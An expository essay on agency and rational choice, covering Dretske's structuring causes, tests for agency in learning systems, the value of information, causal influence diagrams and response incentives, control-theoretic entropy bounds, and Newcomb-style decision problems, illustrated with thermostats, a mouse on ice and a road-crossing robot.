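As Ludwig summarizes it, Jaegwon Kim's general problem for this solution is that physiology can provide structuring causes as well as triggering ones. An engineer could describe every change to the network's weights during training as a change in voltages, without mentioning cold rooms. Dretske later accepted that he had run this problem together with the problem of how meaning can affect behaviour when it depends on relations between the brain and the outside world. He agreed that his account should mainly address the second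 problem. Ludwig thinks the threat from physiology is exaggerated anyway. A desk holds up a computer because the desk is solid, and also because of electrostatic forces at the two surfaces. These explanations don't compete, because the desk's microstructure explains its solidity.

Ludwig's own main objection is that a state acquires its meaning too late. On Dretske's account, a state comes to represent cold only when learning connects it to an output because it has been indicating cold. By then, the connection already exists, so what the state represents can't explain how the connection was made. Dretske replied that citing the meaning points us to the earlier correlation, which caused the connection. Ludwig asks why we don't cite the correlation instead.

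An engineer can explain why the network turns on the boiler by saying that certain readings were correlated with cold rooms during training, and this explanation leaves out nothing that matters to the engineer. Ludwig's objection is therefore a serious problem for a theory of how beliefs explain behaviour, but it does not affect the more modest claim that past correlations explain a system's wiring.

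Ludwig also objects that a learned connection between one state and one movement cannot explain how one belief can lead to many kinds of behaviour. If I believe you have insulted me, I may do nothing, return the insult, or start plotting your downfall, depending on my temperament and what else I believe and want. Perhaps this variety is part of what a thermostat lacks, since it uses its reading in only one way.

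*Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports a common criticism that Dretske explains why a type of state causes a type of movement, when his critics wanted to know how meaning contributes to each individual movement. The training explains why this network starts the boiler when the room is cold, but it doesn't show that meaning had any part in starting the boiler this morning.

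Stephen Stich and Shawn Lockery object that learning doesn't give a state a precise enough meaning. Monarch butterflies taste foul because of a substance they store from milkweed, and birds that eat them learn to avoid them. Viceroy butterflies look like monarchs but don't store the substance, and some monarchs have none either. After a few bad meals, a bird enters a certain state whenever it sees any of these butterflies, and stays away. The state could represent foul-tasting monarchs, all monarchs, or monarchs and viceroys together.

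On Dretske's theory, the bird's state represents whatever explains the learning, which here means foul-tasting monarchs. Lockery and Stich reply that if a rat gets food only some of the times it presses a lever during a flash of light, its state would then represent only the rewarded flashes, even though all the flashes look the same to the rat. If a state instead represents everything that triggers it, it can never be mistaken, so it isn't much like a belief. Lockery and Stich agree with Dretske that explaining an animal's behaviour requires its history as well as its circuitry, because the circuitry alone doesn't explain why one rat presses the lever when its identical twin does not.

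*Dretske and the causality of reasons* rejects the comparison between the thermostat and the duke altogether. English uses "because" for both, but Dutch has *doordat*, which fits only the thermostat, and *aangezien*, which fits only the duke because it suggests someone considering what to do. This shows that Dutch speakers distinguish the two cases, but it can't settle whether reasons are a kind of cause. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, makes a related distinction that doesn't depend on any one language. If he misses a lecture because he overslept, oversleeping is a reason *why* he missed it, but not a reason *for which* he did. A robot's programming and surroundings provide its structuring and triggering causes, which are reasons why it behaves as it does, but whether it has any reasons for which it acts is a further question.

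### A mouse on the ice

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, also look for the missing ingredient in what shapes a system's behaviour, but propose a test for it. They define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

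In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse scores 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

An ordinary causal graph of this has three variables, with an arrow from the mouse's decision D to its position X, and another from X to its utility U. Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each, which fixes how the original variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of X is the chance of slipping, given by p, the mechanism of U is the location of the cheese, given by q, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule. Arrows between mechanism variables show whether changing one would change another.

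If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.3. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that q = 0.1, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. The graph therefore gets an arrow from the mechanism of U to the mechanism of D. If the experimenter leaves q at 0.9 but makes the ice so slippery that p = 0.25, the mouse should try to go left to slide right. So there is also an arrow from the mechanism of X to the mechanism of D.

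The mouse has to be able to learn about these changes. If the experimenter moves the cheese in a single trial without warning, the mouse will go right as usual. The test requires changing the odds for every trial and waiting until the mouse has finished learning. Covering a sensor is a different kind of intervention, because it changes what an agent perceives on one occasion without changing its policy.

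Further interventions show what the mouse is after. If the experimenter gives the mouse the same chance of cheese wherever it ends up, it no longer has a reason to respond to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. The location of the cheese matters in its own right, because U has no further effects in the graph that could explain the mouse's interest in it. The experimenter also checks that the mouse stops responding to the location of the cheese when its decision no longer affects where it ends up. If the mouse does stop, the procedure labels D a decision and U a utility. This method finds by experiment which parts of a causal influence diagram are decisions and utilities, while other methods assume them.

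Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct graph under strong assumptions. The agent must choose optimally after every possible change and always break ties the same way. The experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way. The procedure can also miscount agents, because it treats a robot and the person the robot is helping as one agent if they share a single utility. The labels depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If the experimenter leaves the utility out of the graph, the procedure labels the utility's causes as utilities instead.

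### The thermostat with and without its designer

If someone modifies the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room gets cold and leave it running as the room gets colder. The thermostat responds to changes in temperature but not to a change in what its own action does, so by this definition it isn't an agent.

If the designers had known about the change, however, they would probably have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Once the policy is frozen after training, it won't adapt to a change in the effects of its actions, so the policy alone is generally not an agent. The training process is an agent, because training in a different environment would have produced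 a different policy. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

This is close to Dretske's idea of a structuring cause. The mechanism variable for D describes how the system turns percepts into actions, and the arrows leading into it show what shaped that arrangement. A percept affects D directly, so it is a triggering cause. But Dretske asks what actually shaped the system, while Kenton and colleagues ask what would have happened if the world had been different. Dretske also considers what a state is correlated with, whereas the mouse's policy has to respond to what its actions lead to. Finally, Dretske gives the thermostat no credit for its designer's understanding, while Kenton and colleagues can count the designer as part of the agent.

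The two approaches agree about the lucky network. Reversing the heater's effect would not have changed the random number generator's output, so the network fails the test even if we include the process that created it. The trained network passes if we include its training. An engineer with access to both processes could check this by changing the heater and rerunning each process, although no experiment on the finished networks would distinguish them.

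The definition is also broad enough to include systems that only make predictions. Kenton and colleagues analyse a system with two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts the reward for each one. The critic itself counts as an agent, because it would make different predictions if the rewards changed. By the same reasoning, an image classifier plus its training process would count as an agent whose goal is to match the labels.

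### Learning to heat the house early

Butlin argues that Dretske's conditions are too weak because image classifiers, which he thinks aren't agents, meet them. His example is AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, some pattern of activity becomes correlated with pictures of pandas, and the network learns to output "panda" when the pattern occurs, partly because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all of Dretske's conditions, though it doesn't seem to pursue any goal.

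Butlin contrasts this with reinforcement learning. During training, AlexNet receives the correct label for each image, and its answer doesn't affect which image comes next. A reinforcement learner receives only a numerical reward, and its actions affect what it will perceive later. To do well, it often has to take an action that brings no immediate benefit but makes a later reward possible. Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental and proposes that reinforcement learners are agents because they are capable of it.

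Q-learning, one of the methods he describes, works by estimating the total future reward for taking each action a in each state s. This estimate is Q(s, a). After each action, the learner adjusts the estimate in the direction of an error,

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new state, a′ is the action that currently looks best there, and γ is a discount on future rewards.

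Suppose a learning thermostat can start the boiler at five in the morning, which loses it 1 point for fuel. If the house is warm at seven, it earns 10 points. All its estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and for simplicity it corrects the whole error each time. The first time it starts the boiler early, the error is −1, so its estimate for heating early falls to −1. At seven it earns 10 points, and its estimate for having a warm house rises to 10. The next time it heats early, the error is −1 + 0.9 × 10 − (−1), or 9, so its estimate for heating early rises from −1 to 8. It will now heat early because doing so leads to a warm house two hours later. An ordinary thermostat with a timer might also heat early, but not because it had learned that doing so earns more points.

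### Whether a model of the world is enough for reasons

Being an agent in this minimal sense might not amount to acting for reasons. Butlin later argued (2023) that reinforcement learners act for reasons if they use a model of their environment to choose their actions. The Q-learning thermostat stores only how good each action has turned out to be. A model-based thermostat separately stores that heating at five makes the house warm at seven and that a warm house is worth 10 points, and it calculates what to do from these. Butlin argues that such a system represents facts that count in favour of its action, given its goals, and acts on the basis of those facts.

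The two thermostats behave differently when circumstances change. If the family goes on holiday and a warm house no longer has any value, the model-based thermostat can stop heating as soon as it receives the new value. The other will keep heating until it has gone through enough mornings without reward. If the model-based thermostat learns that the heater now cools the house, it can change its policy without more training, so it might pass Kenton and colleagues' test without its designer. The model-based thermostat also partly answers Ludwig's point about insults, since the same information can lead to different actions when the goals differ.

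*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) goes further and treats this ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions as the essence of agency. On that account, the Q-learning thermostat would not be an agent, although it is one by Butlin's standard.

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, doubts that a system acts for reasons just because it uses a model. Dung treats agency as having five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. A system can score high on some and low on others. Choosing actions by calculating their outcomes belongs to goal-directedness, whereas acting for reasons belongs to intentionality and is more demanding. Parts of the human brain also calculate the outcomes of movements, using representations that we can't reflect on or consciously experience. Dung worries that if calculating outcomes were enough, the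 movements these parts control might count as intentional actions.

Dung therefore proposes two conditions for the reasons to belong to the system as a whole. The first is that the system has beliefs, meaning states of information that it can combine with one another and with different goals, and that it adjusts to new evidence. Dung thinks that some present or near-future model-based systems may meet this condition. The second is that the system can reflect on its reasons as reasons, and endorse or revise them as a result. To meet the second, the model-based thermostat would have to be able to consider whether the family's comfort is a good reason to burn gas at five in the morning.

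Dung offers these conditions as jointly sufficient for acting for reasons and leaves open whether they are necessary, so they don't show that a system without reflection fails to act for reasons. Butlin could accept them and still say that model-based systems act for reasons of a simpler kind. Requiring reflection would also exclude Dretske's bird and perhaps most animals. But Dung has a point that something must distinguish a system's reasons from calculations that merely happen inside it, and having a model does not obviously do that.

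Butlin and Dung both keep a causal condition. Butlin's systems use their representations to choose what to do, and Dung assumes that reasons are, or are represented by, mental states that cause behaviour. On either view, a system that reflected well on its reasons while a timer operated the boiler would not be acting for those reasons.

### Beliefs and preferences as causes

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose a definition of agency that includes this causal condition. They say that an agent's actions must be intentional, rational and explainable. An action is intentional if the agent's beliefs and desires cause it, rational if it follows from the agent's model of the world, and explainable if an observer can trace it back to those beliefs and desires. They base these criteria on Davidson's philosophy of action.

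Active inference is a theory from neurobiology that describes how an agent could meet the criteria. The agent's beliefs are probabilities for the hidden state of the world, and its preferences are expressed as higher probabilities for the observations it favours. It chooses the action with the lowest expected free energy, which is lower when the agent expects to observe what it prefers or to learn something useful. Every step from belief to action is an explicit calculation, so an engineer can look up which beliefs and preferences led to a given choice.

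A thermostat has something like the first two ingredients, since the bend in the strip tracks the temperature and the dial sets the preferred one. Together they cause the heating to come on, through a mechanism that is easy to trace. By these criteria, the thermostat lacks a model from which the action could follow, because nothing in it represents the fact that running the boiler warms the room.

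Wilson and colleagues illustrate their proposal with an animal in a T-shaped maze. One arm contains cheese and the other an electric shock, and the cheese is equally likely to be in either arm. The animal can enter the left arm, enter the right arm, or first visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it enters an arm, it cannot leave. An active inference agent will visit the cue first, even if it plans only one step ahead, because the information is valuable in itself.

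They measure the animal's agency at each point by its empowerment, the largest amount of information that its choice of action could carry about what it will observe next. At the start, empowerment is 1 bit because the left and right arms both offer an even chance of cheese or shock, which leaves the animal only two distinguishable options. In an arm, every action has the same result, so empowerment is zero. After the animal sees the cue, its three actions lead to three different observations, so empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits.

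The result depends on how the experimenter divides up the observations. Wilson and colleagues note that in a standard software version of the maze, which has 24 possible observations, empowerment is at its maximum from the start. Empowerment also doesn't depend on what the animal wants. If they calculated it from what a cheese-loving agent would actually do, it would always be zero, because such an agent only takes one course.

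A more serious problem is that empowerment doesn't test whether beliefs cause actions. Wilson and colleagues calculate it from the agent's beliefs about what each action would lead to, allowing for any way of choosing among the actions. An agent that held the same beliefs but chose by rolling dice would have the same empowerment at each point, even though its beliefs had no effect on its choices. To tell the two agents apart, an experimenter would have to change each agent's belief about where the cheese is and see whether it turned the other way. This is easy with an active inference agent, which stores its beliefs explicitly, but in a trained network the experimenter would first have to find the belief.

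## Looking before crossing a road

In their 1995 textbook, Russell and Norvig consider an agent that steps into a busy road without looking both ways while a large truck is coming fast. They argue that the agent is not rational, even though the definition of rationality seems to excuse it because nothing in its percept history shows the truck. Crossing without looking is too risky, they say, and an ideal agent would have looked first, because looking is also an action and raises expected performance.

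The point about risk implies that a blind agent should wait, which it can do without any percept. But looking is useful only if what the agent sees can change what it does, so here rationality seems to require a link between perception and action, though whether it does depends on the numbers.

### What a look is worth

Suppose a delivery robot is standing at a kerb and there is a 5% chance that a truck is coming. A safe crossing is worth 10 points, being hit is worth −1,000, and waiting is worth 0. If the robot crosses without looking, its expected score is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000, or −40.5. It should therefore wait every time, although the road is clear 19 times out of 20.

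A robot with perfect sight can cross when the road is clear and wait when it isn't, which gives an expected score of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. The value of information of an observation is the amount by which it raises the agent's best expected utility. Here it is 9.5 − 0 = 9.5, so the robot should give up at most 9.5 points to look. If the time spent turning its camera reduced its score by 1 point, it should still look. If the reduction were 10 points, it should wait without looking.

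Real sensors make mistakes. Let a be the probability that the sensor is right, whether or not there is a truck. A robot that crosses exactly when the sensor reads "clear" has an expected score of

9.5a − 50(1 − a).

A sensor that is right 90% of the time is therefore worth 3.55. For one that is right 80% of the time, the formula gives −2.4, which is worse than always waiting, so the best policy ignores the sensor and its value is zero. A sensor has positive value only if it is right more than 50/59.5, or about 84%, of the time.

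Crossing is worthwhile only if the chance of a truck is below 10/1,010, or about 0.99%. A "clear" reading from the 90% sensor lowers the chance from 5% to about 0.6%, so the robot should cross. The same reading from the 80% sensor lowers it only to about 1.3%, so the robot should still not cross.

In this situation, a rational robot's action must not depend on its percept. A robot that acted on the 80% sensor would do worse on average than one whose sensor had been unplugged. If a rational action must always be caused by a percept, then the unplugged robot is irrational, even though it has the best policy available.

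Two sensors can also be useful together when neither is useful alone. Suppose the robot has two 80% sensors whose errors are independent, and it crosses only if both read "clear". When both do, the chance of a truck is about 0.3%. The policy's expected score is 0.95 × 0.64 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.04 × 1,000, or 4.08. We therefore can't decide whether an agent should respond to a percept without knowing what else it perceives.

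### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version of the idea in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner in a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

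The 90% sensor shows how the proof works. We can split the expected score for each action according to what the sensor reads:

| Reading | Cross | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| "Clear" | 8.55 − 5 = 3.55 | 0 |
| "Truck" | 0.95 − 45 = −44.05 | 0 |
| Total | −40.5 | 0 |

A robot that doesn't look has to choose a whole column, and the better total is 0. A robot that looks can choose the better entry in each row, which gives 3.55 + 0. Choosing row by row can never be worse than choosing one column, because the robot could always pick the same column in every row. In symbols, if f(j, k) is the contribution of action j when the reading is k, then

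Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

The two sides are equal only if one action is best whatever the reading. With the 80% sensor, that action is waiting, which is better in both rows.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, makes the theorem's assumptions explicit. Looking must not change the state of the world or what the available actions lead to. He recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a plot summary that would spoil a crime novel for someone by revealing the villain. The agent must also be certain that it will update its probabilities correctly and then choose the best action. If it knew that it would choose the worst one, it would be better off not looking. The theorem belongs to a decision theory that separates actions from the states they are performed in, and the theorem can fail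 when an agent's choices are evidence of what somebody has already predicted.

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow question two further assumptions. They imagine an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in 60 directions, numbered from 0 to 59. An observer can tell where it points only to within one place. She is offered two bets at 60 cents each, one that wins a dollar if the number is even and one that wins a dollar if it is odd. If the hand points to 53, she learns only that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she'll buy the bet on even and lose. If the hand points to an even number, she'll buy the bet on odd and lose as well. If she doesn't look, even and odd are equally likely, so she'll decline both bets and keep her money.

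Good assumed that the things one might learn exclude each other, whereas here they overlap. Ahmed and Salow argue that the observer can't work out the exact position from having learned "52, 53 or 54", because she doesn't know that this is precisely what she has learned. They add that we can act on beliefs without knowing what they are, as Chrysippus' dog does when it smells that its quarry took neither of two paths and sets off down a third. They accept that philosophers disagree about whether inexact perception works like this. Robots can often avoid the problem, since a program can take the sensor's exact reading as its input.

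Their other example concerns people who dislike risk in a way that violates standard theory. Many people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Yet they would rather have $1 million for certain than a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Suppose one of 100 tickets is drawn to settle these gambles, and a person can find out before choosing whether the drawn ticket is among the 11 for which her choice matters. If it is, the two choices become identical, so she can't keep both preferences. In at least one of the two cases, she should therefore expect that looking would lead her to choose an option she now rejects, or at least leave her open to choosing it.

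How much this damages Good's theorem depends on whether such preferences are rational, which Ahmed and Salow leave open. *Can free evidence be bad?* finds that the theorem also does not hold for agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, given the plausible theories of how such agents should decide.

To avoid both examples, Ahmed and Salow propose instead that a rational agent will make its action depend on the true answer to any question whenever it can do so freely. This includes "vacuous" dependence, where the agent does the same thing whatever the answer, so the 80% sensor is no exception. The agent doesn't have to learn the answer. In their example, a bettor programs a computer to place a bet according to what a coin is made of, and may never find out what that is.

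We could do something similar at the road by installing a barrier that drops when a truck is coming. A robot with no camera could set itself to roll forward whenever the barrier doesn't block it. It would cross exactly when no truck was coming and score 9.5. The expected score rises because crossing depends on whether there is a truck. Perception is one way to create that dependence, and often the only practical one, but the argument from expected utility doesn't favor it over other ways.

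### The road as a diagram

With a causal influence diagram, we can work out what an agent might need to respond to before measuring any probabilities. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define it as a graph with no cycles and three kinds of node: decisions, utilities, and structure nodes for everything else. The arrows represent causal influence. An arrow into a decision is called an information link, because it shows what the agent observes when it decides. Every node except the decision has a fixed rule for how it depends on its causes, and the agent's policy is the rule for the decision. Here we label the decisions in advance, unlike Kenton and colleagues.

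For the robot with one sensor, the diagram has four arrows:

- Truck → Reading
- Reading → Decision
- Decision → Utility
- Truck → Utility

Everitt and colleagues say that a policy responds to a variable if some intervention on the variable would change the decision in some circumstances. The variable has a response incentive if *every* optimal policy responds to it. With the 90% sensor, the truck has a response incentive, because the only optimal policy is to cross only when the sensor reads "clear", and removing an approaching truck would normally change the reading and so the decision. With the 80% sensor, the truck has none, because the robot should always wait. Exactly at the threshold, the truck also has none, because always waiting is as good as obeying the sensor.

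Whether a diagram leaves room for a response incentive depends only on its arrows. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, state the criterion as three conditions. In a diagram with one decision, a response incentive on a variable X is possible if and only if:

- there is a directed path from X to something the agent observes;
- there is a directed path from the decision to a utility;
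- that observation is still connected to the utility once we take into account the decision and everything else the agent observes.

The truck meets all three conditions. It affects the reading, the decision affects the score, and the reading carries information about the truck, which also affects the score.

Suppose there is also black ice on the road, which the robot cannot detect. The ice affects how the crossing goes, but there is no path from it to anything the robot observes, so the robot cannot respond to it. Learning about the ice could still have value, just as a pilot whose altitude sensors are irreparably broken would benefit from knowing the plane's altitude but can't respond to it. The path can also be indirect. If a dispatcher's order sends the truck, the robot may have to respond to an order it never sees, because the order affects the truck and the truck affects the reading.

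The condition about the decision fails if the robot is locked in a cage on the pavement. The robot may see the road perfectly, but its choice doesn't affect its score, so an optimal policy can ignore the road.

The remaining condition excludes observations that add nothing, such as a billboard across the street or a screen that repeats the sensor's reading. The screen is correlated with the truck, but anyone who already has the reading learns nothing more from the screen. The general test, d-separation, traces paths through the diagram in either direction. The path from the screen runs back to the reading, back to the truck and then forward to the utility, and observing the reading blocks it.

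Paths behave differently where two arrows meet, because observing a common effect opens a path between its causes. Suppose glare from the sun can spoil the robot's reading, so that both the glare and the truck have arrows into the reading. Glare has nothing to do with trucks, but once the robot has a reading of "clear", whether there was glare affects how far it should trust that reading.

Suppose there is glare half the time, and the sensor is right 80% of the time in glare and always right otherwise. For a robot that cannot detect glare, the sensor is right 90% of the time overall, which gives an expected score of 3.55. A robot that can detect glare should wait when there is glare and trust the sensor when there isn't, for an expected score of 0.5 × 9.5, or 4.75. Observing the glare therefore adds 1.2 points, and the optimal policy responds to it.

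### What the diagram leaves open

The diagrams for the 80% and 90% sensors are identical, though only the better sensor gives the robot a reason to respond to the truck. The criterion therefore tests only whether a diagram permits a response incentive, or "admits" one in the paper's term. If a variable fails the criterion, no choice of probabilities and payoffs can create a response incentive, because some optimal policy will always ignore the variable. If it passes, Everitt and colleagues prove that some choice would create one, though the 80% sensor shows that not every choice does.

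They acknowledge that the method does not measure how strong an incentive is and that it requires knowing the causal structure in advance. It also covers only one decision, but looking and then crossing involves two. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) gives a complete graphical test for the value of information over several decisions. It applies to "soluble" diagrams, in which, roughly, the agent never lacks relevant information from an earlier decision. A robot can fall outside this class if it acts on a look to the left and has forgotten that look by the time it acts on a look to the right. The 2022 paper leaves response incentives for future work, and *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024) addresses diagrams that are not soluble.

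An agent's optimal response may be unwelcome to everyone else. In an example from *Agent Incentives*, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. The example assumes that gender has no effect on grades, but that race influences which school a student attends and the school influences grades. An optimal model can ignore gender, but it may have to respond to race through the school, even though it never sees an applicant's race. If the model has no access to the school, it no longer has an incentive to respond to race. In other cases, designers may want such an incentive, for example to make a machine respond to its shutdown button.

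Diagrams can also distinguish the need to respond to the truck itself from the need to respond to something correlated with it. Suppose the robot has no camera, but the dispatcher rings a bell at the crossing whenever he sends a truck. His order is a common cause of the bell and the truck. If all trucks come on his orders, the bell is as good as perfect sight and is worth 9.5. Every optimal policy responds to the bell and to the order that causes it, but none responds to the truck, because no path leads from the truck to the decision. If someone drove a truck onto the road without an order, the bell would stay silent and the robot would cross in front of the truck.

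This does not lower the robot's expected score, because unordered trucks have probability zero. To maximize expected utility here, the percept must cause the action, but the danger need not cause the percept. In the barrier example, the danger affects whether the robot crosses without the robot perceiving it. Neither case therefore supports requiring that the fact that makes an action right cause the action through perception.

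### How much sensing adds to control

Engineers distinguish closed-loop control, which uses information from sensors, from open-loop control, which doesn't. A throttle or a hand brake is an open-loop device. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd prove a limit on how much closed-loop control can improve on open-loop control.

They measure disorder by entropy, which for a variable X with probabilities p(x) is

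H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. If X is the initial state of a system and C is the state of the controller, the bound is

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

The left side is the entropy that a controller with a sensor removes. ΔH_open is the most a controller could remove without a sensor. I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system and the controller, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Each bit of information the controller has about the system therefore lets it remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

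The simplest example is a controller that acts on a single random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and can only flip it or keep it. If the controller is blind, the bit stays random whatever it does, so the controller removes 0 bits of entropy. With perfect sight, it can flip every 1 and keep every 0, so the result is always 0 and the controller removes 1 bit. If its sensor is right 90% of the time, the result is 0 with probability 0.9. That leaves 0.47 bits of entropy, so the controller removes 0.53 bits. The sensor supplies the same amount of information, so the controller does as well as the bound allows.

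Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, proves the bound by treating a controller with a sensor as a collection of blind controllers, one for each reading. After a reading, the controller applies a fixed action to the remaining possibilities. A blind controller could do the same, so the action can remove at most ΔH_open of uncertainty. The reading itself has already removed I(X; C) on average, and adding the two gives the bound. The proof requires ΔH_open to be the most that blind control could achieve from *any* starting distribution, because a reading may leave a distribution whose uncertainty is easier to reduce than the original's.

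The value of sensing depends on what the controller can do. If it had a button that set the bit to 0 whatever its current value, it could remove all the disorder without a sensor. Chaotic systems, in which small differences grow, are at the other extreme. If every available action doubles the range of possible positions at each step, a controller needs at least 1 bit of information per step to stop the uncertainty from growing.

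A controller can remove entropy and still fail at its task. If the aim was 0 and the controller misread the bit every time, it would turn every 0 into a 1 and keep every 1. It would still remove a full bit of entropy, but the result would always be wrong. Information can also have no practical value. The 80% sensor at the roadside supplies about 0.06 bits of information about the truck but doesn't help the robot. In the flip-or-keep task, a sensor of the same accuracy would remove about 0.28 bits of entropy.

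The bound also lets us infer that if a controller removes more disorder than any blind controller could, its state carried information about the system at least equal to the difference. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* connects this inference with the agent-like structure problem. The inference doesn't show that the controller has a sensor, because the information can come from a common cause, as with the timer-driven vacuum robot. If a timer sets both the random bit and the controller, so that the controller flips the bit exactly when the timer has made it a 1, the controller removes 1 bit of disorder and has 1 bit of mutual information with the system without having a sensor.

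## A predictor that has foreseen the choice

In the roadside example, whether a truck was coming did not depend on how the robot would respond to its sensor. But if someone has predicted how an agent will respond to what it sees, and has arranged the situation accordingly, an agent that takes the best action given each percept can end up much poorer than one that does not.

### Two transparent boxes

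The philosopher Robert Nozick published the best-known case, Newcomb's problem, in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it expected the agent to take only that box.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) analyses a variant by Gary Drescher in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the large box if and only if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing both full.

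If the agent sees the million, it gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one. If the large box is empty, it gets $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking only the large one. Taking both is the best action given either percept, so an ideal rational agent in Russell and Norvig's sense would always do it. But the four possible policies have these average results:

| On seeing the large box full | On seeing it empty | Average |
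|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |

An agent with the best policy gets the million 99% of the time and $1,000 otherwise. An agent that always takes both boxes gets $1,001,000 in the 1% of cases where the predictor is wrong, but it usually finds the large box empty and leaves with $1,000.

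Russell and Subramanian score whole agent functions, which leads to the opposite conclusion. If the possible environments include a room with a predictor, the agent that leaves the $1,000 behind scores higher.

Derek Parfit's story of a hitchhiker has the same structure. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, the passenger gains nothing by paying, but the driver will usually leave behind anyone who wouldn't pay. Yudkowsky and Soares note that some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes, and they suspect this is because the two stories are told differently.

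### Causal, evidential and functional decision theory

Decision theorists disagree about what an agent should suppose when it considers an action. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, express three answers as formulas. Let D be the agent's decision, O what it observes, U its utility and R its decision rule, which is the mechanism variable for D in Kenton and colleagues' graphs. The agent maximises one of these:

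- Causal decision theory: E[U | do(D = d), O = o]
- Evidential decision theory: E[U | D = d, O = o]
- Functional decision theory: E[U | do(R = r)]

A causal decision theorist asks what her action would cause. In Newcomb's original problem, let p be the probability that the opaque box is full. Her action can't change p, so taking one box is worth 1,000,000p and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, and she takes both whatever p is.

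An evidential decision theorist judges an action by what she would expect if she learned she had taken it. Taking one box is strong evidence that the predictor foresaw this, so its expected value is $990,000. The expected value of taking both is $11,000, so she takes one. But when the boxes are transparent, she takes both, because her choice can't give her any more information about a box she can see into.

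Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory, in which an agent asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best result. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work, both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048. Similarly, an accurate model of the agent's reasoning will reach the same conclusion as the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems computing the same function "subjunctively depend" on it.

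When this agent sees the million and considers taking both boxes, it supposes that its procedure gives the answer "both" on seeing a full box. The predictor would then probably have foreseen this and left the box empty. So even with the million in view, the agent compares an expected $990,010 for leaving the $1,000 with an expected $11,000 for taking both boxes, and it leaves the $1,000.

MacDermott and colleagues attribute this result to the agent not updating on its observation when it evaluates a rule, because the functional formula has no O = o in it. They call this property "updatelessness". They note that an agent using an updateless version of causal decision theory would also leave the $1,000, so the result does not require the unusual kind of dependence.

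The kind of dependence matters in other problems, such as a prisoner's dilemma between two exact copies. Each copy does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A causal decision theorist defects because her choice does not affect her copy's choice. A functional decision theorist cooperates because the same procedure produces both choices. An evidential decision theorist also cooperates, because her cooperation is evidence that her copy cooperates too.

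### Paying after the coin has landed

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* describes an agent that is asked to give up money for no reward it will ever see. A trustworthy and accurate predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent learns of the game only after the coin has landed tails, and it will never meet Omega again.

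A policy of paying earns $4,950 on average (0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100), and a policy of refusing earns nothing. Anyone who knew about the game in advance would want to commit to paying. But once the coin has landed tails, paying appears only to lose the agent $100.

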